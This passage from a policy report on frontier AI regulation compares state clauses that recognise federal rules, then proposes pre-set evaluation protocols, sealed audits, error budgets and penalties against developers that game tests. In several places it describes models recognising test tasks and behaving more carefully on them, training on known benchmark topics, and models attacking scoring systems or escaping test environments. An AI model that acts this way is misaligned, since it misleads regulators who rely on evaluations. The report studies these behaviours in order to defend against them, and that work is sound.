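In the three American states, a state body can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead of the state's. These clauses are narrower than a general doctrine of recognised standards, which none of the three states has.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal rule if its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and the rule is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer could then comply with the federal rule instead of SB 53's section on incident reporting, but the rest of the act would still apply, including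 the requirements to publish a safety framework and transparency reports.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its clause, in the S.8828 amendments, closely follows California's but also requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they submit the original.

Illinois goes much further than the other two states. Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires the federal rule to address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the state's, and to make large developers undergo independent audits equivalent to Illinois's own or stricter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit condition as the notable addition to the other states' clauses. The House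 passed the bill by 110 votes to 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendment, so the clause went to the governor as the Senate had approved it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Must the federal rule require outside audits? | No | No | Yes |
| What federal compliance replaces | The section on incident reporting | The duty to report incidents | The Act, as far as the federal rule's requirements are met |
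| Must the state receive copies of incident reports? | No | Yes | No |

All three states also require developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Because the states' deadlines differ, the same federal rule could qualify in one state but not in another. If Congress required developers to report incidents within ten days, a developer could use its federal report to satisfy California, which allows 15 days, but would still have to file separate reports in New York and Illinois within 72 hours.

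A designated guidance document would also gain legal force that it lacks at the federal level, where guidance may be purely voluntary. In each of these states, a developer that declares it will follow a designated document and then fails to do so has violated state law. This protects the states from developers that would choose the federal route to avoid enforcement.

### What Illinois would accept

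Section 17 is awkwardly drafted. Under it, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security "shall designate" one or more federal rules, although there may be none that meet the conditions. It also requires the federal audit to cover a developer's incident reporting, so a federal audit identical to Illinois's own could fail to qualify. The Illinois audit checks compliance with Section 10, on safety frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in Section 15.

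It is also unclear how much of the Act a qualifying federal rule would replace. A developer that follows one is in compliance "with this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. Read literally, this clause could excuse the developer from duties the federal rule doesn't mention, such as protecting whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reads the clause as covering only the "corresponding requirements". This reading is more sensible because it gives the words "to the extent" an effect, and because the legislature had no obvious reason to drop its whistleblower rules in exchange for a federal audit.

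No state appears to have designated a federal rule yet. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (July 2026) treats a qualifying federal framework as something the administration might adopt. The president had signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. That review could not meet Illinois's requirements, because it is voluntary and because the government conducts it, not an independent third-party auditor.

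The pending FRONTIER Act, which would require an annual outside audit, is the most obvious candidate for recognition under Illinois's equivalence clause. As introduced, the Act would override Illinois's audit duty, so developers would have little need for the state's permission to follow the federal rule instead. The clause would matter more under Representative Trahan's reported rewrite, because Illinois's law could survive, and the state would then have to decide whether the federal audit was close enough to its own.

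### SB 813's reuse clause

Section 8898.1(h) of California's SB 813, as reproduced by CalMatters, requires the Government Operations Agency to avoid duplicate obligations as far as practicable. One way is to accept reports, assessments or audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements", provided that they also "satisfy the requirements of this section".

The proviso removes most of the clause's legal effect, because work done for another regime counts only if it would have met California's requirements anyway. The clause saves an organisation from doing the same work twice but does not lower the standard. The equivalence clauses are more lenient, because a developer that follows a designated federal rule doesn't have to meet every detail of the state rule it replaces.

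The clause probably benefits evaluators rather than developers, because it is in the section on how the agency designates IVOs. An evaluator whose security controls had already passed an audit for another government could submit that audit with its application, and the agency could accept it if it covered the information California wanted.

Under SB 813, a foreign evaluation might still help a developer in a California lawsuit. The agency must consider standards from international bodies when it writes its criteria. If it identified a European standard, an audit that followed that standard could count as relevant evidence in court.

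### An EU report offered in Illinois

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory has fixed the weaknesses in its hacking evaluation. It tests the release version of a new model on several realistic networks, and the developer includes the laboratory's report in its file for the EU's AI Office in March 2028. Later that year, the developer has to produce its first annual audit for Illinois. It sends the laboratory's report instead and argues that it should not have to pay for the same work twice.

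| What Illinois requires | What the EU report contains |
|---|---|
| Assessment of catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight | Largely matches for hacking; other risks need other reports |
| Assessor with expertise in frontier model safety | Probably matches |
| No financial interest between the developer and the assessor, and no pay that depends on results | Unknown until Illinois sees the contract |
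| Description of the methods used | Matches |
| Finding on whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10 | Missing |
| Material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements | Missing |
| Detailed assessment of internal controls and of the senior staff responsible | Missing |
| List of personnel, conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signed certification | Probably incomplete |

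Most of these items are missing because the laboratory tested the model and did not audit the company.

Even a complete report would not qualify, because Section 17 accepts only designated federal rules and gives the Illinois agency no power to recognise a foreign regime such as the EU's. The developer therefore has to hire an auditor.

Even if the legislature deleted the word "federal", the Code would have trouble qualifying. It requires outside tests of models, with the exceptions described above, but not the annual outside audit that Illinois requires. Some of its deadlines for reporting incidents are also later. A signatory has up to ten days to make its first report of an incident that caused a death, while Illinois allows 72 hours.

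The EU report would still save the developer some work. SB 315 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the developer can take much of that from the report. It can also give the report to its Illinois auditor, who may use it as evidence that the developer did the testing it promised in its framework.

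A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would recognise outside rules much more loosely. It would shield a developer from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it and publish a transparency report. A developer with a substantially similar protocol would count as having met those conditions if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

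A commitment to the EU Code, together with a suitable protocol, could shield a developer from liability in Illinois for a disaster, even if the Code's exceptions meant that no outsider had evaluated the model. Illinois would then give the Code more weight than the European Commission does, since the Commission does not accept adherence to the Code as conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Less duplication, more shared mistakes

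The case for recognising other regimes is strong where the work is purely administrative. If a developer reports the same incident to four authorities on four forms, the last three add no information, and filling them in takes time that engineers could spend on the incident. Repeated audits also use up scarce evaluators' time, and separate tests produce more false alarms. Suppose three regulators each run their own test, each test wrongly fails 5 percent of harmless models, and the errors are independent. A harmless model then has about a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.95³) of failing at least one test.

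Separate tests catch more dangerous models than a single test only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Evaluators read the same research and use similar methods, so their tests are likely to miss some of the same models. Suppose three regulators each run a test that misses 10 percent of dangerous models, and half of each test's misses come from a blind spot all three share. About 5 percent of dangerous models would then pass all three tests, compared with 10 percent if two of the regulators simply accepted the third's result. A fourth or fifth test of the same kind would hardly lower the 5 percent, so a regulator that wants protection from another regime's mistakes needs a different kind of test.

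In aviation, mutual recognition has spread one regulator's mistake to others. Authorities in Europe and elsewhere had accepted much of the US Federal Aviation Administration's work on the Boeing 737 MAX under agreements to recognise one another's certificates. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Several foreign authorities then grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did, and the European agency carried out its own review before allowing it to fly again. They could do this because they had kept the power to withdraw their acceptance and enough expertise to use it.

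The state clauses are weaker on this point. Each state judges a federal rule by its requirements and purpose, and none of the clauses requires the state to check whether the rule has caught any dangerous models. California and New York must withdraw a designation if the federal rule stops meeting their conditions, but a rule could meet them all even if federal officials ignored the reports they received. California and Illinois might not see those reports themselves.

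The other two states should adopt New York's requirement to send copies, which costs the developer almost nothing and lets state officials notice a pattern that federal officials have missed. Illinois's audit condition is a more expensive safeguard, but it is also worth keeping because an auditor may find problems that the developer did not report.

Regulators can safely accept one another's forms, deadlines and verified facts, such as which version of a model an evaluator tested. They should be much more cautious about accepting a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A regulator that does accept such a finding should receive the full report, keep the power to run its own tests of the model, like the power in Article 92 of the EU AI Act, and spend some of the money it saves on a test that the other regime has not run.

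## Fixing the test before the results are known

Even a good standard leaves choices to the people who run an evaluation, such as which tasks to use and how long to keep trying. An evaluator who makes those choices after seeing the scores can reach a convenient conclusion without reporting any false numbers. A pre-set procedure prevents this by requiring the developer, the evaluator and the regulator to agree on the tests, scoring, pass mark and consequences in a written protocol before any of them knows how the model performs.

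Honest evaluators also need a protocol. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20 percent. METR announced the correction publicly, but if a legal threshold had fallen between a model's old and new estimates, the correction would have moved the model below it, and outsiders could only have guessed at METR's motive.

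### What a protocol has to fix

| What the protocol fixes | Abuse it prevents | Who might commit it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, and what it leaves out | Presenting a result about office networks as proof of general safety | Developer |
| The model version, with its tools and filters | Submitting a weaker version than customers will get | Developer |
| The tasks, or how the evaluator draws them | Preparing the model for known tasks; picking tasks it is likely to fail | Developer; evaluator |
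| Elicitation effort | Stopping early to save money or please a client | Evaluator |
| Scoring, including how cheating counts | Choosing the rule that gives the preferred answer | Evaluator |
| Number of attempts and retests | Repeating the evaluation until the model passes | Developer |
| Pass mark | Moving the line once the score is known | Regulator |
| What follows a fail | Bargaining a fail away; imposing a harsher penalty than announced | Developer; regulator |
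| What reopens the result | Withdrawing a pass for political reasons; keeping one that new evidence contradicts | Regulator; developer |

The claim has to name a field of work, because METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. METR also sees little point in asking whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best, because the error bars are too wide. A pass mark should therefore apply to one end of the uncertainty range rather than to the best estimate. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it should apply to the upper end.

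The rule on cheating can affect the result more than anything else in the protocol, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so an evaluator that sets the rule after seeing the results is effectively choosing the outcome.

The protocol should usually fix the method of drawing tasks but keep the tasks themselves secret. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks would take a person between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for models in 2025, and that the topic of each was public. A developer could distort its model's score by training on those topics, even by accident. If the tasks are drawn at random from a large secret pool after the developer has handed over the model, the developer has much less to prepare for.

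A rigid protocol can keep an evaluator from pursuing something unexpected that it notices during testing. The evaluator should be free to investigate and to report what it finds separately. A dangerous ability discovered this way should count against the model, but extra tests outside the protocol should never turn a fail into a pass.

### How the FDA agrees on a trial in advance

The closest working precedent is the special protocol assessment, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run under a 1997 law. A company planning an important drug trial asks the agency to agree that the design could support approval. According to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the agreement covers critical elements such as which patients may enter, the dose, the outcomes the trial will measure and the planned analyses. Trials that have already begun don't qualify, and the agency aims to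 review each proposal within 45 days.

After testing begins, the agreement can change only if the company and the FDA both consent in writing, or if the director of the reviewing division decides that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging whether the drug is safe or works has emerged since testing began. If the company makes substantive changes to the trial without permission, the agreement no longer binds the FDA, although the agency may still approve the drug based on the data.

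Before it rescinds an agreement, the division must give the company written reasons and offer a meeting. It may also consult outside experts. If it goes ahead, the company gets another meeting and can appeal. The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1 percent of them.

An agreement doesn't guarantee approval, because the FDA still reviews the whole application. But in the federal court opinion *Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. United States FDA*, Judge Engelmayer (2015) described such an agreement as requiring the FDA to approve the drug if the company follows the procedure and the drug meets the agreed benchmarks. If a federal judge and the agency can read the same arrangement so differently, an AI protocol should state exactly what passing entitles a developer to.

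### The ANCHOR agreement

The judge was describing an agreement that the FDA had withdrawn. The drug company Amarin made Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. On 6 July 2009, Amarin and the FDA agreed on the design of a trial called ANCHOR. It would measure triglycerides over 12 weeks in patients who already took statins, which lower cholesterol, but still had high triglycerides. This measurement was a stand-in for heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, the outcomes doctors really cared about.

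The FDA also would not accept an application until Amarin had enrolled at least half the patients for REDUCE-IT, a separate trial that would provide direct evidence by counting cardiovascular events. Amarin told the court that this condition cost more than $100 million and delayed its application by over 16 months.

ANCHOR met every numerical target in the agreement. Vascepa lowered patients' triglycerides by 21.5 percent relative to placebo. Amarin applied for approval on 21 February 2013.

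By then the assumption behind the trial was in doubt. *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (Rosebraugh, 2015), a senior FDA official's sworn statement, describes three trials of other triglyceride-lowering drugs in patients on statins. The results of ACCORD-Lipid appeared in March 2010, those of AIM-HIGH in December 2011 and those of HPS2-THRIVE, which had 25,673 patients, in March 2013. The drugs improved the patients' blood readings, but none of the trials showed a significant reduction in cardiovascular events.

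On 16 October 2013 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 against approving the new use before REDUCE-IT finished. The agency rescinded the ANCHOR agreement on 29 October. Amarin's shares fell 15 percent in early after-hours trading, according to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013). Amarin (2013) told investors that the advisers would have favoured approval if the FDA had asked them about the use the agreement covered. Amarin appealed through three levels of the agency and lost. In its refusal letter of 27 April 2015, the FDA acknowledged that the company had run the trial as specified and met its goals.

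The FDA had a good scientific reason to withdraw, because approval would have encouraged patients to take a drug for a benefit that nobody had yet demonstrated. REDUCE-IT later found about a quarter fewer major cardiovascular events among patients on Vascepa, and in 2019 the FDA approved the drug for reducing cardiovascular risk. Nobody could have predicted that result from ANCHOR, because other drugs had produced similar blood readings without the benefit.

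The timing of the rescission is harder to defend. The FDA and Amarin amended the agreement in May 2010, two months after the ACCORD-Lipid results, and the agency rescinded it only after Amarin had finished the trial and applied. Rosebraugh explains that the FDA was waiting for HPS2-THRIVE, the largest of the three trials, in its decisions about similar drugs. This justifies caution about rescinding, but a protocol can still require the regulator to tell the developer as soon as it has serious doubts.

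The exception was also vague. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that every rescission erodes the value of these agreements and points out that the FDA's 2002 guidance gave no idea of what a "substantial scientific issue" might be. The biotechnology trade association BIO (2016) asked the agency to explain the concept further. The 2018 guidance gives examples, including new data that cast doubt on whether the agreed outcome matters to patients, new safety concerns, and false or missing information from the company. But it also mentions "reevaluation" of existing knowledge, which comes close to letting the agency change its mind without new data.

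A hacking score has the same weakness as ANCHOR's blood readings. If researchers found that models with low scores on capture-the-flag tasks could still break into real networks, every pass based on those tasks would lose its justification, even if the developers had followed the protocol. The protocol should therefore state the assumption that links the score to the danger and describe the evidence that would disprove it.

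The FDA can safely agree with a company on the critical elements of a drug trial in advance because a drug can't be trained to behave differently in a trial. An AI developer could train its model on the test tasks, so an AI regulator has to agree on the method in advance while keeping some of the tasks secret.

### A pass with an error rate and an end date

A protocol also needs to state how often a pass may be wrong and how long it remains valid. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) offers a detailed proposal for both, covering a deployment, which is a model together with its prompts, tools, memory and limits. The developer claims, at a stated level of confidence, that the deployment fails on less than a stated share of tasks for a specified mix of uses until a set date. If the claim expires, a monitoring alarm sounds or someone changes the configuration, a fallback such as human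 staff takes over the work.

In the main example, the failure rate must be below 5 percent. The evaluator checks 400 tasks and passes the deployment if it finds 11 or fewer failures. A deployment whose true failure rate is 5 percent or higher then has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing.

That guarantee fails if the model recognises test tasks and handles them more carefully, so the proposal uses **sealed outcomes**. The evaluator randomly selects which of the real tasks arriving in deployment will count. Before the first task arrives, the evaluator publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, which keeps the list secret and prevents later changes. The model completes all its tasks without information about which ones count. An independent adjudicator then judges the selected outcomes, and the evaluator reveals the list.

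To estimate the benefit, deVadoss calculates how often an audit would pass a deployment whose true failure rate is 6 percent. If the deployment recognises every test task and cuts its failures on them by 60 percent, an ordinary audit passes it 74 percent of the time. If it recognises half of the tasks, an ordinary audit passes it 9 percent of the time. A sealed audit passes it 0.2 percent of the time in both cases.

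An **error budget** limits the total chance of a false pass over a series of tests. Without one, a developer could resubmit a bad model until it passed by chance. If each test has a 5 percent false-pass rate, the chance of at least one false pass in 24 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 percent.

In a simulation of 24 successive tests, deVadoss compares three rules. At each test the deployment has a 70 percent chance of being acceptable. Otherwise its failure rate is exactly at the limit, so it should not pass.

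| Rule for retests | Chance of at least one false pass | Acceptable deployments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted error rate each time | 1% | 21% |
| Keep the same permitted error rate | 23% | 94% |
| "Alpha-investing": a pass adds to the budget and a fail reduces it | 34% | 92% |

According to deVadoss, keeping the same error rate "gives nothing", because it offers no guarantee across the series. Yet it did slightly better than alpha-investing on both measures here. Alpha-investing guarantees a limit on, roughly, the share of passes that are false, which could matter if many more of the deployments were bad. Halving is the better rule for a dangerous ability, where one false pass might be very harmful, but it works only if the protocol allows few retests, since almost nothing in the simulation passed after the fifteenth.

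A developer could also declare a mix of uses that is easier than its customers' actual mix. In simulated cases where the true failure rate was above the limit, this raised the false-pass rate from 0.2 to 46 percent. A large enough penalty for departing from the observed mix brought the rate back to 0.2 percent, but deVadoss proves that some small exaggeration can still benefit the developer under any finite penalty.

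An average failure rate can hide a small group of tasks that fail much more often, even when everyone is honest. If 1 percent of tasks have a 15 percent failure rate and the rest have a 2 percent rate, an audit of 400 tasks passes the deployment 85 percent of the time. Under ordinary random sampling, an audit would need about 31,200 tasks to check that 1 percent properly. A final study shows that counting only the AI's failures makes withdrawing it look like an improvement, even when the human fallback costs more than the failures it prevents.

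The proposal leaves two attacks open. A developer that controls the adjudication can have failures recorded as successes, and sealing will not reveal this. The mix of uses can also shift in response to the model's behaviour. For example, a model that handles difficult requests badly may drive away the customers who make them, so an audit of the remaining traffic would not show how the model performs when they return. The developer would then face the penalty for a change it may have caused but did not declare.

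All the studies are synthetic, and deVadoss tested no language model. A bigger obstacle for frontier models is that a sealed audit needs real traffic, so it comes too late for a decision about release. An average over ordinary traffic is also a poor measure of the risk from attackers, who choose the uses in which the model is most dangerous. The sealed draw, the error budget and the expiry date would still be useful in a test before release.

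### Defective and outdated tests

A fixed test can give wrong results even if nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, selected by human reviewers, with automatic tests that check each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected solutions that worked. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the problem did not ask for.

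The 82 flawed problems are about 16 percent of the full benchmark, so the audit doesn't show that most of it is broken. But OpenAI selected problems that its model often failed, so the audit was poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad solutions.

In a test of dangerous ability, these flaws would make a model look safer than it is. If a model must complete fewer than 8 of 40 hacking tasks to pass, one that completes 9 should fail. But if faulty scoring misses two of those successes, the model scores 7 and passes.

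OpenAI had encouraged others to switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. A law that named either benchmark would have required evaluators to keep using a defective test until the legislature changed the law. A protocol can reduce this problem by requiring specialists to solve every task before the evaluation and by specifying in advance how the evaluator will replace any task later found to be faulty.

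A sound test can also become too easy. METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks that human experts have timed. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to determine where the curve lies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR introduced those tasks only in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*. For Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, Understanding AI reports a time horizon with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

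Whether this matters depends on the claim being tested. A model that completes every hacking task has plainly failed a test meant to show that it can't hack. But if the rule is that a model's time horizon must be below 40 hours, or no longer than its predecessor's, a test that is unreliable above 16 hours may not show whether the model meets it. In that case, the protocol should record "no result", which must not count as a pass.

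### A sample protocol for network break-ins

The following protocol is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative. It applies to the ability that the laboratory in the earlier example tried to test.

| Item | Term | Published or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Without expert human help, the model can break into fewer than 5 percent of ordinary office networks, given ten attempts at each. The claim excludes factories, hospitals and all other dangers. | Published |
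| Model | The release checkpoint with all its tools, in a version that does not refuse requests. The developer files a digital fingerprint of it before the draw. | Published, except the model itself |
| Tasks | The evaluator randomly draws 72 simulated networks, plus ten spares, from a pool of 300. Two specialists who did not build a network must already have broken into it. | Method published; networks secret; sealed list published before the test |
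| Elicitation | Five attempts per network in the developer's best harness and five in the evaluator's, with up to $200 of computing per attempt. | Budget published; evaluator's prompts secret |
| Scoring | A break-in is any attempt that reaches a marked file. Attacking the scoring system or escaping from the test environment also counts. An independent specialist reviews a random tenth of the failed attempts. | Rule published; location of the file secret |
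| Pass mark | No break-ins on any of the 72 networks. | Published |
| Retests | Two a year at most, on 86 and then 99 newly drawn networks. The regulator receives every result. | Published |
| After a pass | The regulator accepts the claim for this version and nothing wider. | Published |
| After a fail | The developer delays release until the evaluator has tested additional safeguards under a separate protocol. | Published |
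| No result | More than ten networks prove defective, or the evaluator cannot finish. The developer gets no protection. | Published |
| Reopening | New evidence that the model can break into such networks, that the pool does not resemble real offices, or that someone supplied false information. The regulator must give notice within 30 days of learning of it. | Published, except details that would help attackers |
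| Expiry | The result lasts six months, or until the developer changes the model or its tools. The protocol lasts a year. | Published |

A model that can really break into 5 percent of such networks has a 0.95⁷², or 2.5 percent, chance of passing the first test. The larger draws reduce this to about 1.2 percent for the first retest and 0.6 percent for the second. This halving rule keeps the model's total chance of passing below 5 percent. The calculation assumes that the networks differ enough to count as independent, so 300 copies of a few templates would not qualify.

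The strict pass mark would also fail many models that satisfy the claim. A model that can break into only 1 percent of the networks would fail the first test about half the time. Allowing one break-in on 110 networks would reduce that failure rate to about 30 percent with almost the same risk of a false pass, but the test would cost roughly 50 percent more. At the maximum budget, computing for the original 72 networks would cost $144,000, and building the pool would probably cost far more.

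The fingerprint stops the developer from substituting another model, and the sealed list stops the evaluator from dropping networks after seeing the results. Afterwards the evaluator shows the list only to the regulator, so that the networks stay secret and can return to the pool. The six-month limit is a judgement about how quickly attackers' tools improve, and the regulator should shorten it if better harnesses appear sooner than expected.

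The protocol's weakest assumption is that the simulated networks resemble real ones. The regulator could check this by paying professional security testers to attack a sample of real office networks each year, with the owners' consent, and comparing the weaknesses they exploit with those in the pool.

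## How developers respond to a test they know in advance

In the sample protocol, a model that can break into 5 percent of office networks has a 2.5 percent chance of passing the first test. If a pass is valuable enough, a developer that knows its model is unsafe may pay for the test even at those odds. The acceptable false-pass rate therefore depends partly on the developer's finances.

### When it pays to apply with an unsafe model

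In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) modelled drug approval with a company that knows whether its product is any good and a regulator that doesn't. The company pays for a trial and profits if the regulator approves the product, even if it is bad. Tetenov showed that the regulator can deter companies from testing bad products by committing in advance to a test whose false-pass rate equals the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval.

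*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and approves 5 percent of useless drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. Suppose, in that case, that there are 20 useless drugs for every useful one and the trial approves 80 percent of the useful ones. Then 56 percent of approved drugs would be useless, although the test has not changed.

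The same reasoning applies to a frontier model. Let *C* be the cost of taking the test, *R* the profit from passing and *a* the false-pass rate. A developer with an unsafe model expects to earn *aR* from an application that costs *C*. Now add a penalty *P* for developers whose models passed but later turn out to be unsafe, and let *q* be the chance that someone finds out. A pass is then worth *R* − *qP* on average, and the developer gains by applying if

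*a*(*R* − *qP*) > *C*.

Suppose the test costs $2 million and a pass is worth $500 million. Without a penalty, the false-pass rate must be at most 2/500, or 0.4 percent, to make applying unprofitable. If a false pass has a 30 percent chance of being discovered and the penalty is $1.5 billion, the expected penalty is $450 million, which reduces the value of a false pass to $50 million. A false-pass rate of 4 percent is then low enough.

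The sample protocol's 2.5 percent would therefore deter this developer only with the penalty. To reach 0.4 percent, the evaluator would have to test 108 networks instead of 72 and find no break-ins. A model that can break into only 1 percent of networks would then fail about two-thirds of the time instead of half.

The 4 percent figure also depends heavily on the chance of discovery, as the table shows for the same $1.5 billion penalty.

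| Chance of discovery | Average value of a pass | Highest false-pass rate that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | 0.4% |
| 10% | $350 million | 0.6% |
| 20% | $200 million | 1% |
| 30% | $50 million | 4% |
| 33% | $5 million | 40% |

Nobody knows the true chance of discovery, and deterrence depends on the developer's estimate of it. If the regulator assumes 30 percent but the developer thinks it is 20 percent, a test with a 4 percent false-pass rate can make it worthwhile for the developer to submit the application the test was supposed to prevent. The regulator should therefore assume a pessimistically low chance of discovery.

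For an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes a drug's approval, Tetenov puts the right false-pass rate at around 15 percent. That rate implies that approval is worth about seven times the cost of the trial. AI tests need a much lower rate because they are so cheap compared with the profits from passing. In the AI example, a pass is worth 250 times the cost of the test. If the profit stayed the same, there were no penalty, and the test cost $500,000, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a limited audit, the false-pass rate would have to be 0.1 percent. A regulator could charge a higher fee to make it more expensive to submit an unsafe model in the hope that it passes, but that would also keep out smaller developers with safe models.

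A single false-pass rate will not suit every developer. Bates and colleagues analysed simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that a company spends $50 million on trials. If approval takes two successful trials, a placebo passes 0.0625 percent of the time. Testing a placebo then loses money on average if approval is worth $10 billion, but makes money if it is worth $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, a standard they describe as looser than typical FDA behaviour, the company would expect to gain $444 million from testing a placebo whose approval is worth $10 billion. An AI regulator should likewise demand stronger evidence from the developers with the most to gain.

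If a pass protects the developer from lawsuits, bluffing becomes more attractive, because a pass is worth more and the penalty for an unsafe model is smaller. In the example, a safe harbour that removed the whole penalty would bring the false-pass rate needed to deter the same developer back down from 4 to 0.4 percent. Small fines add almost no deterrence. Even the $3 million that Illinois can charge for repeatedly missing an audit would be only 0.6 percent of a $500 million profit.

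### What the calculation leaves out

The condition covers only the developer's money. A regulator can satisfy it by making an application for an unsafe model unprofitable by one dollar, even if the model would do $20 billion of harm to other people. If a developer applies anyway, a 4 percent false-pass rate means $800 million of expected harm, compared with $80 million at 0.4 percent. A regulator should therefore treat the false-pass rate that meets the condition as a maximum and set a lower rate where a mistake could be very harmful.

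A developer may apply anyway because it sincerely believes its model is safe. Bates and colleagues assume that applicants know the quality of their own products, so the threat of losing money is enough to screen out the bad ones. But that threat won't discourage a developer that is wrong about its model, so the test has to detect the danger without help from deterrence. With frontier models, such mistakes could easily be more common than knowingly submitting an unsafe model, because developers' own evaluations sometimes miss serious faults.

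Developers can also be unsure how good their product is. Tetenov (2014) found in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* that the rule can still work for unsure applicants under some conditions, but not when a good product is worth vastly more than a mediocre one. In one example, approval is worth 10 to the applicant if the product is good, 1 if it makes no difference and nothing if it is harmful, and the trial costs 0.5. An applicant who sees a 90 percent chance that the product is harmful and a 10 percent chance that it is good still expects to gain 0.34 by running the trial, while the regulator expects to lose 0.06. Frontier AI may resemble this example, since a developer with a small chance of having the leading model has a lot to gain from trying.

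A penalty also can't take more than the developer can pay. If the developer in the example has only $600 million, a $1.5 billion fine deters it no more than a $600 million fine would. The required false-pass rate then falls from 4 percent to about 0.6 percent.

Finally, the condition treats the false-pass rate as fixed, but developers have several ways to raise it.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model that should fail a test has a 4 percent chance of passing each time, and its developer can run the test ten times in private and show the regulator only a passing result. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent.

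Whether the extra attempts make bluffing profitable depends on what they cost. If the developer pays $2 million for each attempt and stops at the first pass, it expects to spend $16.8 million and gain the same amount, so it still makes nothing. If it pays only for the first attempt, it expects to make nearly $15 million. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus similarly conclude in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that when research tests several hypotheses, regulators should correct for the number of tests to the extent that costs don't rise with that number. To deter a developer with nine free retries, the regulator would have to lower the false-pass rate for each attempt to about 0.4 percent.

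Charging full price for every attempt preserves the deterrent but doesn't protect the public from a developer that is wrong about its model. Such a developer may keep paying, and over ten attempts it has the same 34 percent chance of passing at least once.

A regulator can allow further testing without this problem if it counts all the evidence together. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study an applicant that pays once, keeps gathering data and stops when it likes the result. They show that a reward given at the end deters every bad applicant only if it is proportional to an "e-process", a running score of the evidence. For a bad product, the average score is at most 1 no matter when the applicant stops. The chance that a bad product's score ever reaches 25 is therefore at most 4 percent.

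For the office networks, the score could start at 1, rise by 4.2 percent for each network the model fails to break into, and fall by 80 percent for each break-in. For a model that can break into 5 percent of networks, another attempt would not raise the score on average. With a pass mark of 25, a model would pass after failing to break into 79 networks, or 118 if it also broke into one. The false-pass rate would be no higher than 4 percent even if the developer continued testing indefinitely. But if the developer could secretly abandon bad runs and restart from 1, ten runs could bring the rate back up to 34 percent.

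A regulator should therefore look for evaluations that the developer paid for but never reported. It can ask every qualified evaluator to list its work for the developer, including cancelled work, and compare the lists with the developer's payments. The developer should explain any unreported evaluation.

### Picking the best of many variants

Developers can also test many versions of a model and submit the one that scores best. In the best-documented case, Meta tested 27 variants on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Arena's users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) traced all 27 variants to a single month in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and counted 43 when they included Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Companies could keep scores private for the variants they didn't release.

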